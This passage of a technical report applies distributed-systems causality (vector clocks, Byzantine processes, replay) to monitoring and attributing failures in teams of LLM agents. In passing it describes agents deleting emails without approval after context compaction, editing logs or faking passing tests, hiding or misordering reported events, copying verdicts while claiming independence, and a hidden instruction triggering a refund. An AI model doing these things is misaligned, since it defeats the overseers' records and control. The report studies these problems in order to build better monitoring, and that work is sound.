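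| Side effect of a tool | one agent fills a disk and another's command fails | the disk's own log, if it covers both operations | true with such a log, otherwise suspected |

A server can only log what passes through it. If agents work in a shared folder and the harness logs shell commands, many file reads can go unrecorded. A command that runs the tests may read hundreds of files, but the log contains only the command. The operating system can record which files a command opened, which truly links those files to the command, though not necessarily to the model that requested it.

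Vector clocks can include a store if the writer's stamp is saved with each version and every reader merges it. Treating the whole store as a single process is simpler but can produce false alarms. Suppose the Tester writes its failure to one file and the Deployer then reads an unrelated settings file from the same server. If the server has a single clock, the Deployer's stamp will include the failure, and a monitor may conclude that the Deployer ignored a warning. The order in time is correct, but no information about the failure reached the Deployer. With a separate stamp for each file, the write and the read remain concurrent.

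Suspected links carry a similar risk, so a monitor should keep them apart from true ones. For the question of whether news of the failure had reached the Deployer, it can then search for a chain twice:

- If a chain of true links leads from b4 to c2, the news could have reached the Deployer through channels that are known to have carried information.
- If no chain exists even with all suspected links included, the news had not reached it.
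- If every chain depends on a suspected link, the answer is "unknown".

The negative finding also requires a complete list of channels, and Cheriton and Skeen thought it very difficult to guarantee that there are no hidden ones. If a link is missing, the verdicts "definitely" and "not possibly" still hold, but any finding of concurrency could be wrong.

Closing channels may be easier than listing them. In Anthropic's run with 1,000 agents, a complete log at the gateway could have covered every file, note and message that passed between agents. But most agent teams need web access or work with people, and would be much less useful without those channels.

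### How much a server can reconstruct

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a server that works out what agents have read without asking them. It stores shared text in pieces called shards, each with a version number. When an agent fetches a shard, the server records the shard's name and version in that agent's log before returning the text. When the agent later saves its work, the server treats the log as a list of what the agent has read, and rejects the save if any other shard on it has changed since the agent fetched it. With the older HTTP/1.1 protocol, the agents' software needs no changes.

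Each log entry is close to a true link because it identifies both the reader and the version. However, the server makes the entry when a request arrives, not when the agent confirms that it has the text. If the connection breaks in between, the log contains a read that never took place. HTTP/2 can reorder requests, so agents that use it have to declare their reads themselves. A rejected save also works like a message, because the agent learns from it that another agent has changed something, so a monitor should record it as a receive.

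In one of two measurements of the log's coverage, Khan had teams of four GPT-4o-mini agents work on 21 coding tasks, which produced 8,400 logged steps. Khan counted as reads both the agents' fetches and the shard names that appeared in their output without a fetch. Only 26.1% of the 128,622 reads were fetches, and the share ranged from 16.4% to 48.9% across ten subject areas. The rest were references to shards in the conversation history. The count includes only exact names, so fetches probably make up an even smaller share of all reads. Khan's definition also varies between passages, with one requiring a fetch in the same step and another accepting any earlier fetch in the session.

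The low figure under the stricter definition is less of a problem for happened-before than it seems. If an agent fetches a shard at step 5 and uses it again at step 12, the monitor needs no new link, because the agent's own sequence of events connects the two steps. The text only needs to have reached the agent through a recorded channel at least once.

The other measurement is closer to this question. Khan compared the shards that agents reported using with everything they had fetched so far in the session. Across 16,800 paired step logs, the server's log contained 99.8% of the reported references. Agents had fetched 44.3% of the references in the same step and 55.5% earlier. Total coverage was similar with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at between 99.7% and 99.9%.

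These figures depend on the agents' own reports, which were often wrong. In a sample of 400 step-shard pairs from a separate single-agent experiment, two LLM judges found that 32% of reported uses were not real, and a human annotator put the share at 49%. Khan concludes that the log covers less than 70% of genuine reads.

That bound doesn't follow from the over-claims alone. Suppose agents report 1,000 references, of which 998 are in the log and 320 are false. Then at least 678 of the 680 genuine references, or more than 99%, are in the log. The share of reported references that are both genuine and in the log does fall below 70%.

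The over-claims still make the 99.8% unreliable, because they show that the reports poorly measure what agents read. An agent that lists shards it didn't use may also leave out shards it did use, and we can't estimate these omissions from the over-claim rate. Padding a report with shards the agent had already fetched also raises the apparent coverage. Agents could list only shards, so the 99.8% doesn't cover web pages, people or other channels outside the server. Khan notes that even reads between two separate S-Bus systems appear in neither system's log.

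Khan also tried to infer reads from the text that agents wrote, which would give a monitor suspected links. A search for shard names in the agents' recent output found only 7% of the references the agents reported, and none in two of the ten subject areas. GPT-4o, given the agent's output, the list of shards and their current content, found 59%, and 92% of the reads it inferred matched the agents' reports. These results have the same weakness as the 99.8% figure, but they suggest that a simple text search would miss most of the links that a monitor should suspect.

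### What agents can learn from silence

Agents can also learn something when no message arrives. Ben-Zvi's 2011 thesis, *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems*, studies systems in which messages have known time limits. In one example, Charlie's bank account is suspended until he makes a deposit and Bob, at the bank's headquarters, reactivates it. Alice has a cheque from Charlie and will be fined if she tries to cash it before then.

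Suppose Alice's messages reach Bob within five days. When Charlie tells her about the deposit, she can forward the news to Bob, wait five days and cash the cheque. If messages could take any length of time, she would have to wait for word from Bob, directly or through someone else. No chain of messages leads from Bob's reactivation to Alice's visit to the bank, so the two events are concurrent under happened-before, even though the reactivation came first and Alice knows it did.

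The same reasoning applies to the Deployer. Suppose the Tester's harness reports every failure immediately, and every notice arrives within 5 seconds. If the Deployer has received no notice by noon, the Tester had found no failure up to 5 seconds before noon. The Deployer can act on this information, although a message log does not record it. Distributed computing researchers call such informative silences "null messages".

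The Deployer's harness can record the silence by logging the end of the wait as an event, together with the time limit it relied on. As long as the limit holds, a monitor can correctly add a happened-before link from the Tester at 5 seconds before noon to this event, as if the Tester had sent a message then.

This fails if the Tester crashes or loses its connection. Under the rule "deploy unless the Tester objects", every version would then be deployed. A rule that requires a fresh confirmation avoids this because it doesn't rely on silence. Time limits are also realistic only for harnesses, since a Tester whose model hasn't objected yet may still be working.

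Timing can carry information in other ways too. If good versions usually pass within a minute, a Deployer that has waited ten minutes has some reason to expect a failure. This is a guess from experience, so it could give a monitor at most a suspected link.

### When knowledge requires a chain of messages

Ben-Zvi builds on a theorem by Chandy and Misra about what a process can know. A process knows a fact if the fact is true at every point, in every possible run, where the process has the same local state. For an agent, the local state would include its context, weights and instructions. Suppose a fact about the Tester's state is false at one time, and the Deployer later knows that it has become true. If there is no limit on how long messages can take to arrive, a chain of messages must lead from the Tester to the Deployer between those two times.

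The reason is the same as for the Deployer's guard. Without such a chain, the Deployer's local state would be the same in another possible run where the Tester's state hasn't changed yet. The theorem also covers what one agent knows about another's knowledge. If the Coder knows that the Deployer knows of the failure, a chain must lead from the Tester to the Deployer and then to the Coder.

Facts that the protocol fixes in advance are an exception, because a process can know them without hearing from anyone. Accurate shared clocks add more exceptions. For example, at four o'clock each agent knows that the other agents' clocks also show four. Ben-Zvi therefore restricts the question to events that nobody can predict, such as input from outside the system. In systems with time limits, silence can replace some of the messages in a chain, but information about the event still has to travel.

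A monitor can use random codes to detect hidden channels. Suppose the Tester's harness attaches a new random 20-digit code to every failure it records. If the code for b4 later appears in the Deployer's output and the log contains no chain from b4 to that output, the monitor can soundly conclude that there was an unrecorded channel, apart from the tiny chance of a lucky guess. This assumes that the harness generated the code at b4 and that the log hasn't lost any ordinary links. If the code doesn't appear, the monitor can't conclude that there was no channel, because agents can pass on news of a failure in their own words.

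### Concurrent events with a common cause

Without such a code, it is much harder to tell whether two agents communicated. Concurrent events can be closely related because they have a common cause. The log contains some of these causes, and vector clocks can identify them. Taking the smaller value in each entry of two stamps gives the causal past that the two events share. For the failure, [2,4,0], and the deployment, [2,3,2], the result is [2,3,0], so they share five earlier events, including the writing of version 1. If the Deployer had access to that version's code, it could have found the same fault itself, even if no word of the failure had reached it.

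Other common causes lie outside the log. Agents often have the same weights, and their instructions may overlap, so they can act alike without exchanging messages, as people do when they have agreed on a plan in advance. In Ben-Zvi's example, Zoe has arranged to pick Xerxes up at 7:45 to go to the cinema, and neither needs to send another message. But if Zoe can come only when her meetings end by 6:50, Xerxes may end up waiting alone. Similarly, shared weights may lead two copies of a model to choose the same file name or make the same mistake, but they don't enable both copies to respond to an unpredictable event that only one has observed.

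Acting alike isn't always helpful. Suppose five agents each choose one of twenty tasks without consulting the others. If they choose at random, there is about a 42% chance that at least two pick the same task. If they have the same weights and all prefer the first task on the list, a collision is certain. This may have contributed to the conflicts that Mieczkowski and colleagues observed when agents chose their own subtasks. However, each of their teams used a single model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem came from shared weights.

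Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. In Khan's attempt to infer what agents had read, GPT-4o-mini analysed the output of agents that also used GPT-4o-mini. It found 77% of the references the agents reported, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 75%. The models exchanged no messages, and sharing the agents' weights made little difference. The most likely explanation is that both models read the same text and drew the same conclusions. But the task often had a fairly clear answer, so shared weights may matter more when agents have a free choice.

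Matching behaviour is therefore weak evidence of secret coordination. If two reviewers approve the same faulty version in nearly the same words, an investigator can rerun each in isolation with the same inputs. If their responses still match, no hidden channel is needed to explain the original match, although one may still have existed.

It also means that two concurrent reviews may be worth little more than one. If each of two reviewers misses a share p of all faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss the same fault with probability

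p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each reviewer misses a fault with probability p = 10%, the probability that both miss it is 1% if their misses are uncorrelated, 5.5% if the correlation ρ is 0.5, and 10% if they always miss the same faults. In all three cases, the logs would contain two reviews with no messages between them.

A team can estimate the correlation, ρ, by planting known faults. If two reviewers each miss 100 of 1,000 planted faults and their misses are uncorrelated, they should have about 10 misses in common. If they have 55 in common, ρ is 0.5, and the second reviewer catches only 45 of the 100 faults that the first missed.

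## Whether an earlier event influenced a later one

The relation a → b means only that a could have influenced b. An agent can receive a message and then act exactly as it would have without it, and happened-before cannot distinguish this from a case where the message changed what the agent did. Agents can also make the same mistake without exchanging a message, as when two reviewers miss the same fault.

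For an LLM agent, that is a weak statement, because every step an agent takes comes after everything it has received so far and everything the senders did before sending it. In the example, six other events happened before the deployment, c2, and only the failure and its notice did not. If the Deployer had read 400 messages before deploying, all 400 would precede the deployment, including any unrelated to version 1.

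### Three relations in one case

Suppose the Deployer receives four messages in the morning. At noon, its harness shortens the context and drops two of them. At 4 p.m., the Deployer releases version 1 to a tenth of the users.

| Message to the Deployer | Precedes the deployment | In the context at four | Changing it changes the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Version 1 passed" | yes | yes | yes |
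| "Code comments now use a new format" | yes | yes | no |
| "Release to 10% of users first" | yes | no | yes |
| "Do not deploy after three" | yes | no | no |

Vector stamps establish the first relation. Establishing the second requires the exact text that the harness sent to the model before the deployment, and establishing the third requires changing the message and running the agent again.

Presence in the context is neither necessary nor sufficient for influence. The 10% limit was no longer in the context, but the Deployer had written it to a configuration file in the morning, and the deployment command read that file.

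The fault was that the last message had no influence. The stamps show that the instruction reached the Deployer, but the saved context shows that it was no longer in the model's context at four. An investigator with only the stamps might conclude that the model failed to follow an instruction in its context, when the harness had removed it.

Changing one message at a time can also miss a cause. If the Coder had forwarded the Tester's pass to the Deployer, the Deployer would have received it twice. Removing either copy alone might make no difference, even though the Deployer needed at least one.

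### What compaction removes

The shortening at noon is called compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the harness replaces a long context with a summary or a selection. Whatever this step discards does not reach the model later in the session, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). *Slipstream* (2026) reports that compaction is now routine and often happens well before the context is full, because models become less accurate as the context grows, even when it still contains all the relevant information.

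Rules can disappear this way. In an experiment in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction, and about two were missing after the tenth. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told to. The agent complied at first. After a compaction, the user asked it to continue, and it deleted ten emails without approval.

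The vector stamps would be the same if the summary had kept the instruction. To tell the two cases apart, a harness could log which messages each model request contained in full, and save every summary with a list of the messages it replaced. An investigator could then see whether the model had the instruction in full, at most in summary, or not at all. If there was only a summary, someone would still have to read it and judge whether it kept the instruction. Whether the instruction survives in one run is also a poor guide to whether it will in the next, since *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that summaries of longer contexts vary more in length and content.

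A guard that checks the causal past keeps working after compaction because the harness stores the guard's data outside the context. A guard that required an approval before each deletion would have prevented the loss of the ten emails.

### Acting on a value that has changed

A context can also keep information for too long. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent treats a value it has read as a fixed premise until it reads the value again or is told of a change.

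Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, gives a precise condition for one form of this problem. Each operation of an agent has three phases:

1. Read: the agent copies some values from shared memory.
2. Generate: the model works out what to write and which tools to call, which can take seconds or minutes.
3. Write: the agent commits the result.

Suppose agent A reads an entry at time r and commits its result at time w, and agent B writes to the same entry at time u. "Stale generation" occurs if r < u < w and B's value differs from the one A read. For example, a flight-booking agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June. While it drafts the booking, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent then books the 14th. The old date could have influenced the booking, but the new date did not, because no chain of messages leads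 from the change to the booking.

Khan ran 100 sessions of each of three workloads with OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Workload | How the agents work | Sessions with stale generation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-execute | one agent writes a plan, then another carries it out | 1% |
| Triage | three agents handle a ticket in a pipeline, with some overlap | 35% |
| Edit-review | two agents read the same document before either writes | 100% |

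The design of the workloads largely fixed the lowest and highest rates, so these figures show that the detector can tell workloads apart but don't measure how common the problem is. Khan found no cases in 600 traces from an existing collection of agent runs, but few of those runs had agents reading and writing shared data in the way the condition requires. In a scenario modelled on a public example of a shared workspace, 90 of 100 sessions had at least one case. Teams that coordinate through shared files or a database therefore seem most at risk.

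Khan's model assumes that each LLM call is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. The machine-checked proofs do not use this assumption, including the proof that the detector flags exactly the recorded histories that meet the condition. The assumption matters only when inferring from a flagged read that the old value made a difference. If calls were deterministic, a single rerun with the new value would show whether it did, whereas a sampled output can also change by chance. But a flag alone would still not prove influence, because even a deterministic agent might write the same thing for both values.

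To measure influence, Khan gave agents the same context with only the shared value changed. In a controlled triage task, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. In cases from the recorded sessions, it changed in all 43 for a reviewer, 18 of 33 for an engineer and none of 100 for an editor. The reviewer was assessing the document it had read, while the editor wrote its own text regardless. So only 30% of the 143 flags for the reviewer and editor marked a real influence. In all the recorded cases, the agent had read an entry that was still empty, so the rates could differ when one real value replaces another.

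### When the agents' steps all look reasonable

Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a live computing cluster. Agent A had to repair every service running a faulty software image. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a small trial release, by copying one service's current image.

1. A lists the services with the faulty image and finds three.
2. B reads the image of one of them, which is still faulty.
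3. B creates the canary from that image.
4. A repairs the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the faulty image and would have received live traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have had the right image. Lyu and colleagues conclude that neither agent reasoned wrongly. That seems generous to A, whose final check listed the canary. The canary existed before A's report and was in A's context, but A judged it to be outside its task and did not repair it.

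CoAgent notifies an agent when a value the agent has read changes, and lets the agent decide which of its steps depended on the old value. In this case B corrected the canary with a single command. Across ten workloads, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another and used 1.15 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). Restarting an agent after each conflict was slower than running the agents one after another and used 1.83 times as many tokens, partly because it discarded work that the change had not affected. In 5 of 100 trials, the notified agent misjudged whether the change mattered, so an agent's account of what influenced it can guide a repair but does not prove influence.

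An agent can also have the newest value in its context and still act on an outdated plan. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves both a cancelled order and the latest shipping plan, which another agent wrote before the cancellation. It follows the plan and ships the order. In 30 test workflows, an agent that checked only whether its information was current acted on the outdated plan every time. When each plan included links to the versions its planner had received, and software compared those versions with the current ones before any action, all 30 workflows ended correctly. The links show what the planner received, which is enough to catch an outdated plan, but they don't show whether the planner used that information.

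### The decisive error

After a failure, people usually want to know which step caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction, with everything before it unchanged, would turn the failure into a success. If there are several, the paper selects the earliest.

The decisive error often comes before the step that does the damage. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to issue it, and then carries out that decision by calling the refund tool.

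Zhang and colleagues assume that exactly one agent acts at a time, so there is always an earliest mistake. A team of agents acting concurrently may not have one. Suppose the Tester overlooks a fault while the Deployer turns off the automatic rollback, no message connects the two steps, and correcting either would have saved the release. Happened-before does not order either mistake before the other. An investigator could instead report every decisive error that has no other decisive error in its causal past, which in this example means reporting both. If neither agent in the canary case made a mistake, the definition identifies no decisive error there.

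The definition is also unclear about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". If this is taken literally, it repairs all later mistakes too, so even a harmless early mistake would count as decisive. If the agents instead continue on their own after the correction, they may fail again for another reason.

### Replay when outputs are sampled

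Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim that an agent acted because of something in its history needs evidence from running the counterfactual. To run it, an investigator restores the agent and its environment to their state before the action, changes only the part of the history in question, and lets the agent continue on its own.

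Finished transcripts can make agents look especially vulnerable to one route of attack just because most of the tests used it. In one collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful ones arrived through responses from online services, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.6% of the test tasks used this route.

A replay measures different effects depending on what the investigator changes. Removing only the failure notice from the Deployer's context measures the effect of telling the Deployer about the failure. To measure the effect of the failure itself, the investigator has to start the replay before the Tester found it, so that its other consequences, such as a fix the Coder had already begun, can change too.

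Because outputs are sampled, one rerun proves little. Shah therefore redraws a step many times, lets the run continue each time, and compares how often the outcome is bad. Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it, which can make an irrelevant step look like a cause. Suppose the Deployer has a 30% chance of releasing a faulty version, and did so in the recorded run. Redrawing the wording of an earlier, irrelevant status message also redraws the decision, so the share of bad outcomes falls from 100% to 30%. Redrawing the decision also gives 30%, but redrawing any later step leaves it at 100%. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose redrawing still changes the outcome.

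Joint causes need another method. Suppose a release fails only if two independent mistakes both occur, each with a probability of 0.3. If we redraw one and keep the other, the probability of failure falls from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, but redrawing both mistakes lowers the probability by only 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Shah divides this total with Shapley values, which average what each mistake adds when it is the first or the second that we hold fixed:

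½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455

Each mistake gets half of the 0.91. In a synthetic test with the same total, the method estimated 0.44 and 0.45. Shah validated the method only on synthetic models like this one.

Even exact frequencies don't settle whether a message was necessary for the deployment in the actual run. Suppose the Deployer deploys in 90% of reruns with a certain message and in 60% without it. Of every 90 runs in which it deploys with the message, between 30 and 40 would not have led to deployment without it, depending on how many runs would lead to deployment either way. The probability that the message was necessary for the actual deployment is therefore between 33% and 44%. Comparing runs with the same random draws would narrow this range, but Shah notes that this is hard once the contexts differ.

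A replay can also start from the wrong state without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. Five copies of each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the tool failures, and restoring it removed every difference. The final score was the same in all cases, so comparing only final scores would not have revealed the error. The test used no LLM, so it doesn't show how much such errors change what agents do.

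Every replay therefore needs a control run with an unchanged history. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes one method, ReplayRCA, that compares each changed action with a "placebo" replay of the original one. As Shah explains, the outputs of commercial models vary slightly even at the setting meant to remove randomness. This makes exact agreement between runs unlikely, so the control has to compare how often outcomes occur across repeated runs. Some steps, such as payments or emails to customers, cannot be replayed safely. If no realistic substitute for them exists, the influence of an earlier event may have to remain "unknown".

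### Graphs of influence

Because replay is expensive, many methods use only the log. Researchers usually test them on Who&When, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues with 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the decisive errors and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels. They worked from the logs and agreed on the labels, but did not test them by replay. In 2025 the best methods found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

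Results have improved considerably since then. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, have one LLM agent turn the log into a graph. It draws an edge when a later part of the run reused earlier work in a way connected to the failure. A second agent follows the edges backwards and blames an earlier step only if the log supports the edge. These are their figures for finding the exact step, without access to the correct answer to the task:

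| Method | Teams generated by an algorithm | Team designed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 reads the whole log at once | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| CHIEF, an earlier graph method, with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| Adaptive influence graphs with Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |

The gain in the first column over reading the whole log is 11 of 125 failures. In the second column, the new method only ties with older ones, at 17 of 58. Comparisons between papers are also uncertain. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), who developed CHIEF, report 52.0% for it on the first group, not 45.6%.

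An edge in such a graph is a model's judgment about influence. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an edge only if a model judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one and that the earlier one was enough to cause it. It then simulates corrections without executing them. Higher accuracy on Who&When shows closer agreement with the experts who labelled it, which is useful, but it does not show that a correction would have saved the run.

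If the log covers every channel, happened-before can rule out any edge between concurrent events. DCFA checks only that the earlier step comes first in the log, so a model could still connect the failure, b4, to the deployment, c2, if the log lists b4 first.

Executed interventions can provide better labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting an error into a successful run and confirming that the outcome changed. But planted errors may differ from those agents make themselves, and a run that succeeded once might fail when repeated, even without a planted error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also note the lack of any reported measurement of how closely the benchmark's replays match the original runs.

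A graph is most useful for choosing what to replay. With 20 reruns per step, testing all 200 steps of a run takes 4,000 reruns, while testing five candidates from a graph takes 100. If changing one of the five reliably prevents the failure, and the control runs still fail, the investigator has evidence of influence that the graph alone could not give. If no single change does, the cause may be a step the graph left out, or several steps that have to change together.

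## Agents and harnesses as witnesses

Replays and influence graphs both start from a log, which this report has so far assumed contains no false entries. Vector clocks also need every agent to count its events honestly and to have its own entry. A process is called Byzantine if it may deviate from its instructions in any way, for instance by hiding events, inventing them or reporting them in the wrong order. The term covers malfunctions as well as lies, so a harness that restarts its event counter at zero after a crash is Byzantine too. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019) gives a model that fits a hallucinating LLM rather well, because a faulty agent in it can have false memories of its own actions and may not notice that anything is wrong.

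### One process that misreports its order

In *Byzantine-tolerant detection of causality*, Misra and Kshemkalyani (2025) prove that a single Byzantine process makes happened-before undetectable in an asynchronous system, where messages and steps can take any length of time. Two executions, adapted from theirs, show why. The Tester finds a failure in version 1 and sends a notice to the Coder. The Coder tells the Deployer that version 1 is ready, and the Deployer deploys it. The Tester and the Deployer report everything truthfully, but the Coder does not.

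| Error | What the Coder did | What the Coder reports | What the monitor concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed link | received the notice, then wrote to the Deployer | wrote first, then received the notice | the failure and the deployment are concurrent |
| False link | wrote to the Deployer, then received the notice | received the notice first, then wrote | the failure happened before the deployment |

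In the first case, the monitor wrongly rules out that news of the failure could have reached the Deployer. In the second, it may conclude that the Deployer ignored a warning that never arrived.

Questioning the other two agents does not help. All three agents give the same reports in the first case as in a run where an honest Coder did write to the Deployer first, but the failure happened before the deployment in only one of these runs. A monitor that has to answer yes or no is therefore wrong in one of them.

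The paper's general proof relies on consensus, the problem of getting all correct processes to agree on a value. No deterministic algorithm can solve consensus in an asynchronous system if even one process may fail. Misra and Kshemkalyani also show that a list of the Byzantine processes would not be enough. A monitor with the Coder on that list still couldn't determine whether the chain existed. Crashes do much less harm, because a process that crashes has reported accurately up to that point.

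The theorem requires a correct yes or no for every event. A monitor that can also answer "unknown" could count only chains that pass through processes it has reason to trust. Misra and Kshemkalyani define a relation that counts only chains through correct processes, and show that algorithms can detect it in some settings. They doubt its practical use, because nobody inside the system can tell which processes are correct. A team can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which harnesses to trust, but its verdicts then depend on that decision.

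Another approach is to ask several witnesses. If at most f agents are faulty and f + 1 agents directly confirm the same event, at least one of them is correct. Kuznets and colleagues warn that the situation is much more complicated when confirmations travel along chains that branch and intersect. For LLM agents, f is also hard to estimate, since reviewers with the same weights may all make the same mistake.

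### Snapshots and unsafe states

*Impossibility Results for Byzantine-Tolerant State Observation, Synchronization, and Graph Computation Problems* (Kshemkalyani and Misra, 2025) extends the result to ten other problems. These include recording a snapshot (a consistent cut with the state of each process and the messages in transit) and detecting whether a property held in some consistent cut.

A local event may leave no trace at any other process, so a process can hide or invent one without being contradicted. Suppose a team requires a reviewer to be on duty during every deployment. A reviewer that falsely reports being on duty can cause a false all-clear, and one that falsely reports being offline can cause a false alarm. The Tester's discovery of the failure, b4, is also a local event, and no clock can recover it if the Tester hides it and sends no notice.

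Kshemkalyani and Misra conclude that systems with Byzantine processes need something other than fully distributed algorithms, in which each process can access only its own variables. A gateway that observes all the agents' actions would be one alternative.

### What time limits make possible

The impossibility also depends on message delays having no limit. Suppose every message arrives within 5 seconds, and the Deployer hears from the Coder an hour after the Tester sent the Coder its notice. The notice must have reached the Coder before the Coder wrote to the Deployer, whatever the Coder reports.

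*Detecting causality in the presence of Byzantine processes* (Misra and Kshemkalyani, 2024) gives two algorithms for synchronous systems, which have known limits on message delays and on the relative speeds of processes. The first runs 3t + 1 copies of each process, at most t of which may be Byzantine. An event counts only if at least t + 1 copies report it identically, so t faulty copies cannot invent or hide an event. With t = 1, the three agents of the example become 12 processes, and one message between two agents becomes 4 × 4 = 16 messages, plus those the copies need to coordinate.

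The copies must also produce the same output from the same input. Four LLM Coders with sampled outputs would probably write four different programs. Copying the harness makes more sense because it is ordinary software. Four copies of it on separately administered machines could each receive the output of the same model call and agree on what to log. This would protect the log against one compromised machine, but not against a bug that all four copies share.

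The second algorithm needs no copies and tolerates any number of Byzantine processes as long as at least two are correct. It works in rounds and encrypts messages so that a process cannot read one before the others have a record of it. But it assumes processes communicate only through the algorithm, which is unrealistic for agents with shared files and web access. It also leaves out local events, so it could not establish whether b4 or the deployment, c2, took place.

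### Messages that stay sealed until others have seen them

Protocols usually order broadcasts by having each sender list the earlier messages that its own message depends on. Barbaraci and Cachin (2026), in *Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Causal Ordering*, show that a Byzantine process can read a message before the others have received it, then broadcast a message based on it without listing the dependency. The others may receive the second message first, and the two appear concurrent. A dishonest server could use this to read someone's request to register a name and register it first, and a reviewer could use it to copy a colleague's verdict and present it as independent.

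Barbaraci and Cachin therefore define order by what correct processes observe. Each message has a label that fixes its content, but the content stays hidden until more than (n − f)/2 correct processes have scheduled the message for delivery. One message precedes another from a different sender if that many correct processes had scheduled it before any correct process saw the other's label. Their protocol works if fewer than a third of the processes are Byzantine.

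This relation differs from Lamport's. If one verdict precedes another, the second reviewer could have read the first verdict but may not have. If an honest reviewer's verdict does not precede a second verdict, the content of the second was fixed before anyone else could read the first, so the second reviewer cannot have copied the first verdict unless it leaked outside the protocol. Concurrency is therefore much stronger evidence here than in an ordinary message log.

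Each broadcast takes five rounds, and in four of them every process sends a message to every other process. For 1,000 agents, that is about four million messages per broadcast. A team with a trusted gateway could get the same benefit by having the gateway collect both verdicts before showing either.

### Who writes the record

In these theorems, a process both acts and reports on its own actions. In an LLM agent, the model chooses the actions and the harness can record them. If the harness writes the stamps and the model has no access to them, the model cannot report its messages in the wrong order or hide a tool call. The premise that stamps are honest then applies to the harness.

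Misra and Kshemkalyani note that a trusted component can timestamp events correctly, but that using one abandons the assumption of Byzantine processes and does not solve the original problem. This seems a good trade for a team of agents whose operator runs all the harnesses, because people can read and test a harness far more easily than a model.

The harness has to be actually isolated from the agent, because a coding agent with a shell may be able to edit log files on its own machine or find the harness's secret keys. In Anthropic's run with 1,000 agents, each sandbox's only outside connection was a pipe to a gateway, so a log stored at the gateway would have been much harder for the agents to alter.

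Trust is also harder to justify when agents belong to different organisations. If a supplier runs the Tester's harness and a customer runs the Deployer's, either organisation might benefit from a false record after a failed release. The impossibility result then applies to the harnesses themselves.

How much a record can prove depends on who wrote it:

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
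|---|---|---|
| Written by the agent: "I ran the tests and they passed" | the agent made this statement | whether the tests ran, and with what result |
| Written by the agent's harness: the command, its output and a stamp | if the harness is honest, what the agent requested, what came back, and where this belongs in the agent's sequence | whether the tests were adequate, and what else the command did |
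| Confirmed by the receiver: a message signed by the sender's harness and a receipt signed by the receiver's | the message reached the receiver with this content, even if one harness later denies it | whether the content is true, and whether there were other messages that the receiver never confirmed |

A harness can log output accurately and still record a misleading result. If the Tester can edit the test files, it can make the command print "all tests passed" without testing anything. For a record such as b2, which reports that the tests passed, the harness should run the tests itself from a copy that the agents can't change.

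### Signed and hash-chained logs

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved an exact piece of text. If the Tester's harness signs its entry in every stamp, nobody else can invent a higher count for the Tester. This prevents the false link in the Coder's case, because the Coder cannot attach the Tester's latest signed count to a message before receiving that count.

Signatures do not prevent the missed link. Suppose the Deployer's harness is dishonest. It receives the pass, stamped [2,3,0], and then the failure notice, stamped [2,5,0]. An honest harness would stamp the later deployment [2,5,3]. The dishonest one leaves out the notice and stamps the deployment [2,3,2], using the Tester's older count. Every signature is genuine, but the monitor finds no sign that a warning was ignored. *Building a Verifiable Logical Clock for P2P Networks* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2024)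 gives a similar example, in which a process picks an old count from the stamps it has received.

Their system, Chrono, attaches to each stamp a proof that the stamp follows from valid earlier stamps by the usual rules. The proof can come from a group of servers, from trusted hardware or from cryptography alone. An optional check stores the highest count for each identifier and rejects any update that starts from a lower one. This would catch a session that restarts from zero, or two copies of an agent that use the same entry. A proof takes milliseconds with servers or trusted hardware, which is negligible next to a model call, but more than a second with cryptography alone.

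Chrono's rules still seem to leave a gap, because they also accept an update that merges no incoming stamp, which local events need. The Deployer's harness could therefore submit the deployment as a local event after c1 and never submit the failure notice. The proof would be valid unless a rule specific to the application required the notice. This is consistent with a general result by Misra and Kshemkalyani. They prove that cryptography combined with reliable broadcast can prevent false links between messages if fewer than a third of the processes are Byzantine, but can't prevent missed links. Under those conditions, as with an unstamped channel, the monitor can trust the orderings it finds among messages, but not a finding that two events were concurrent.

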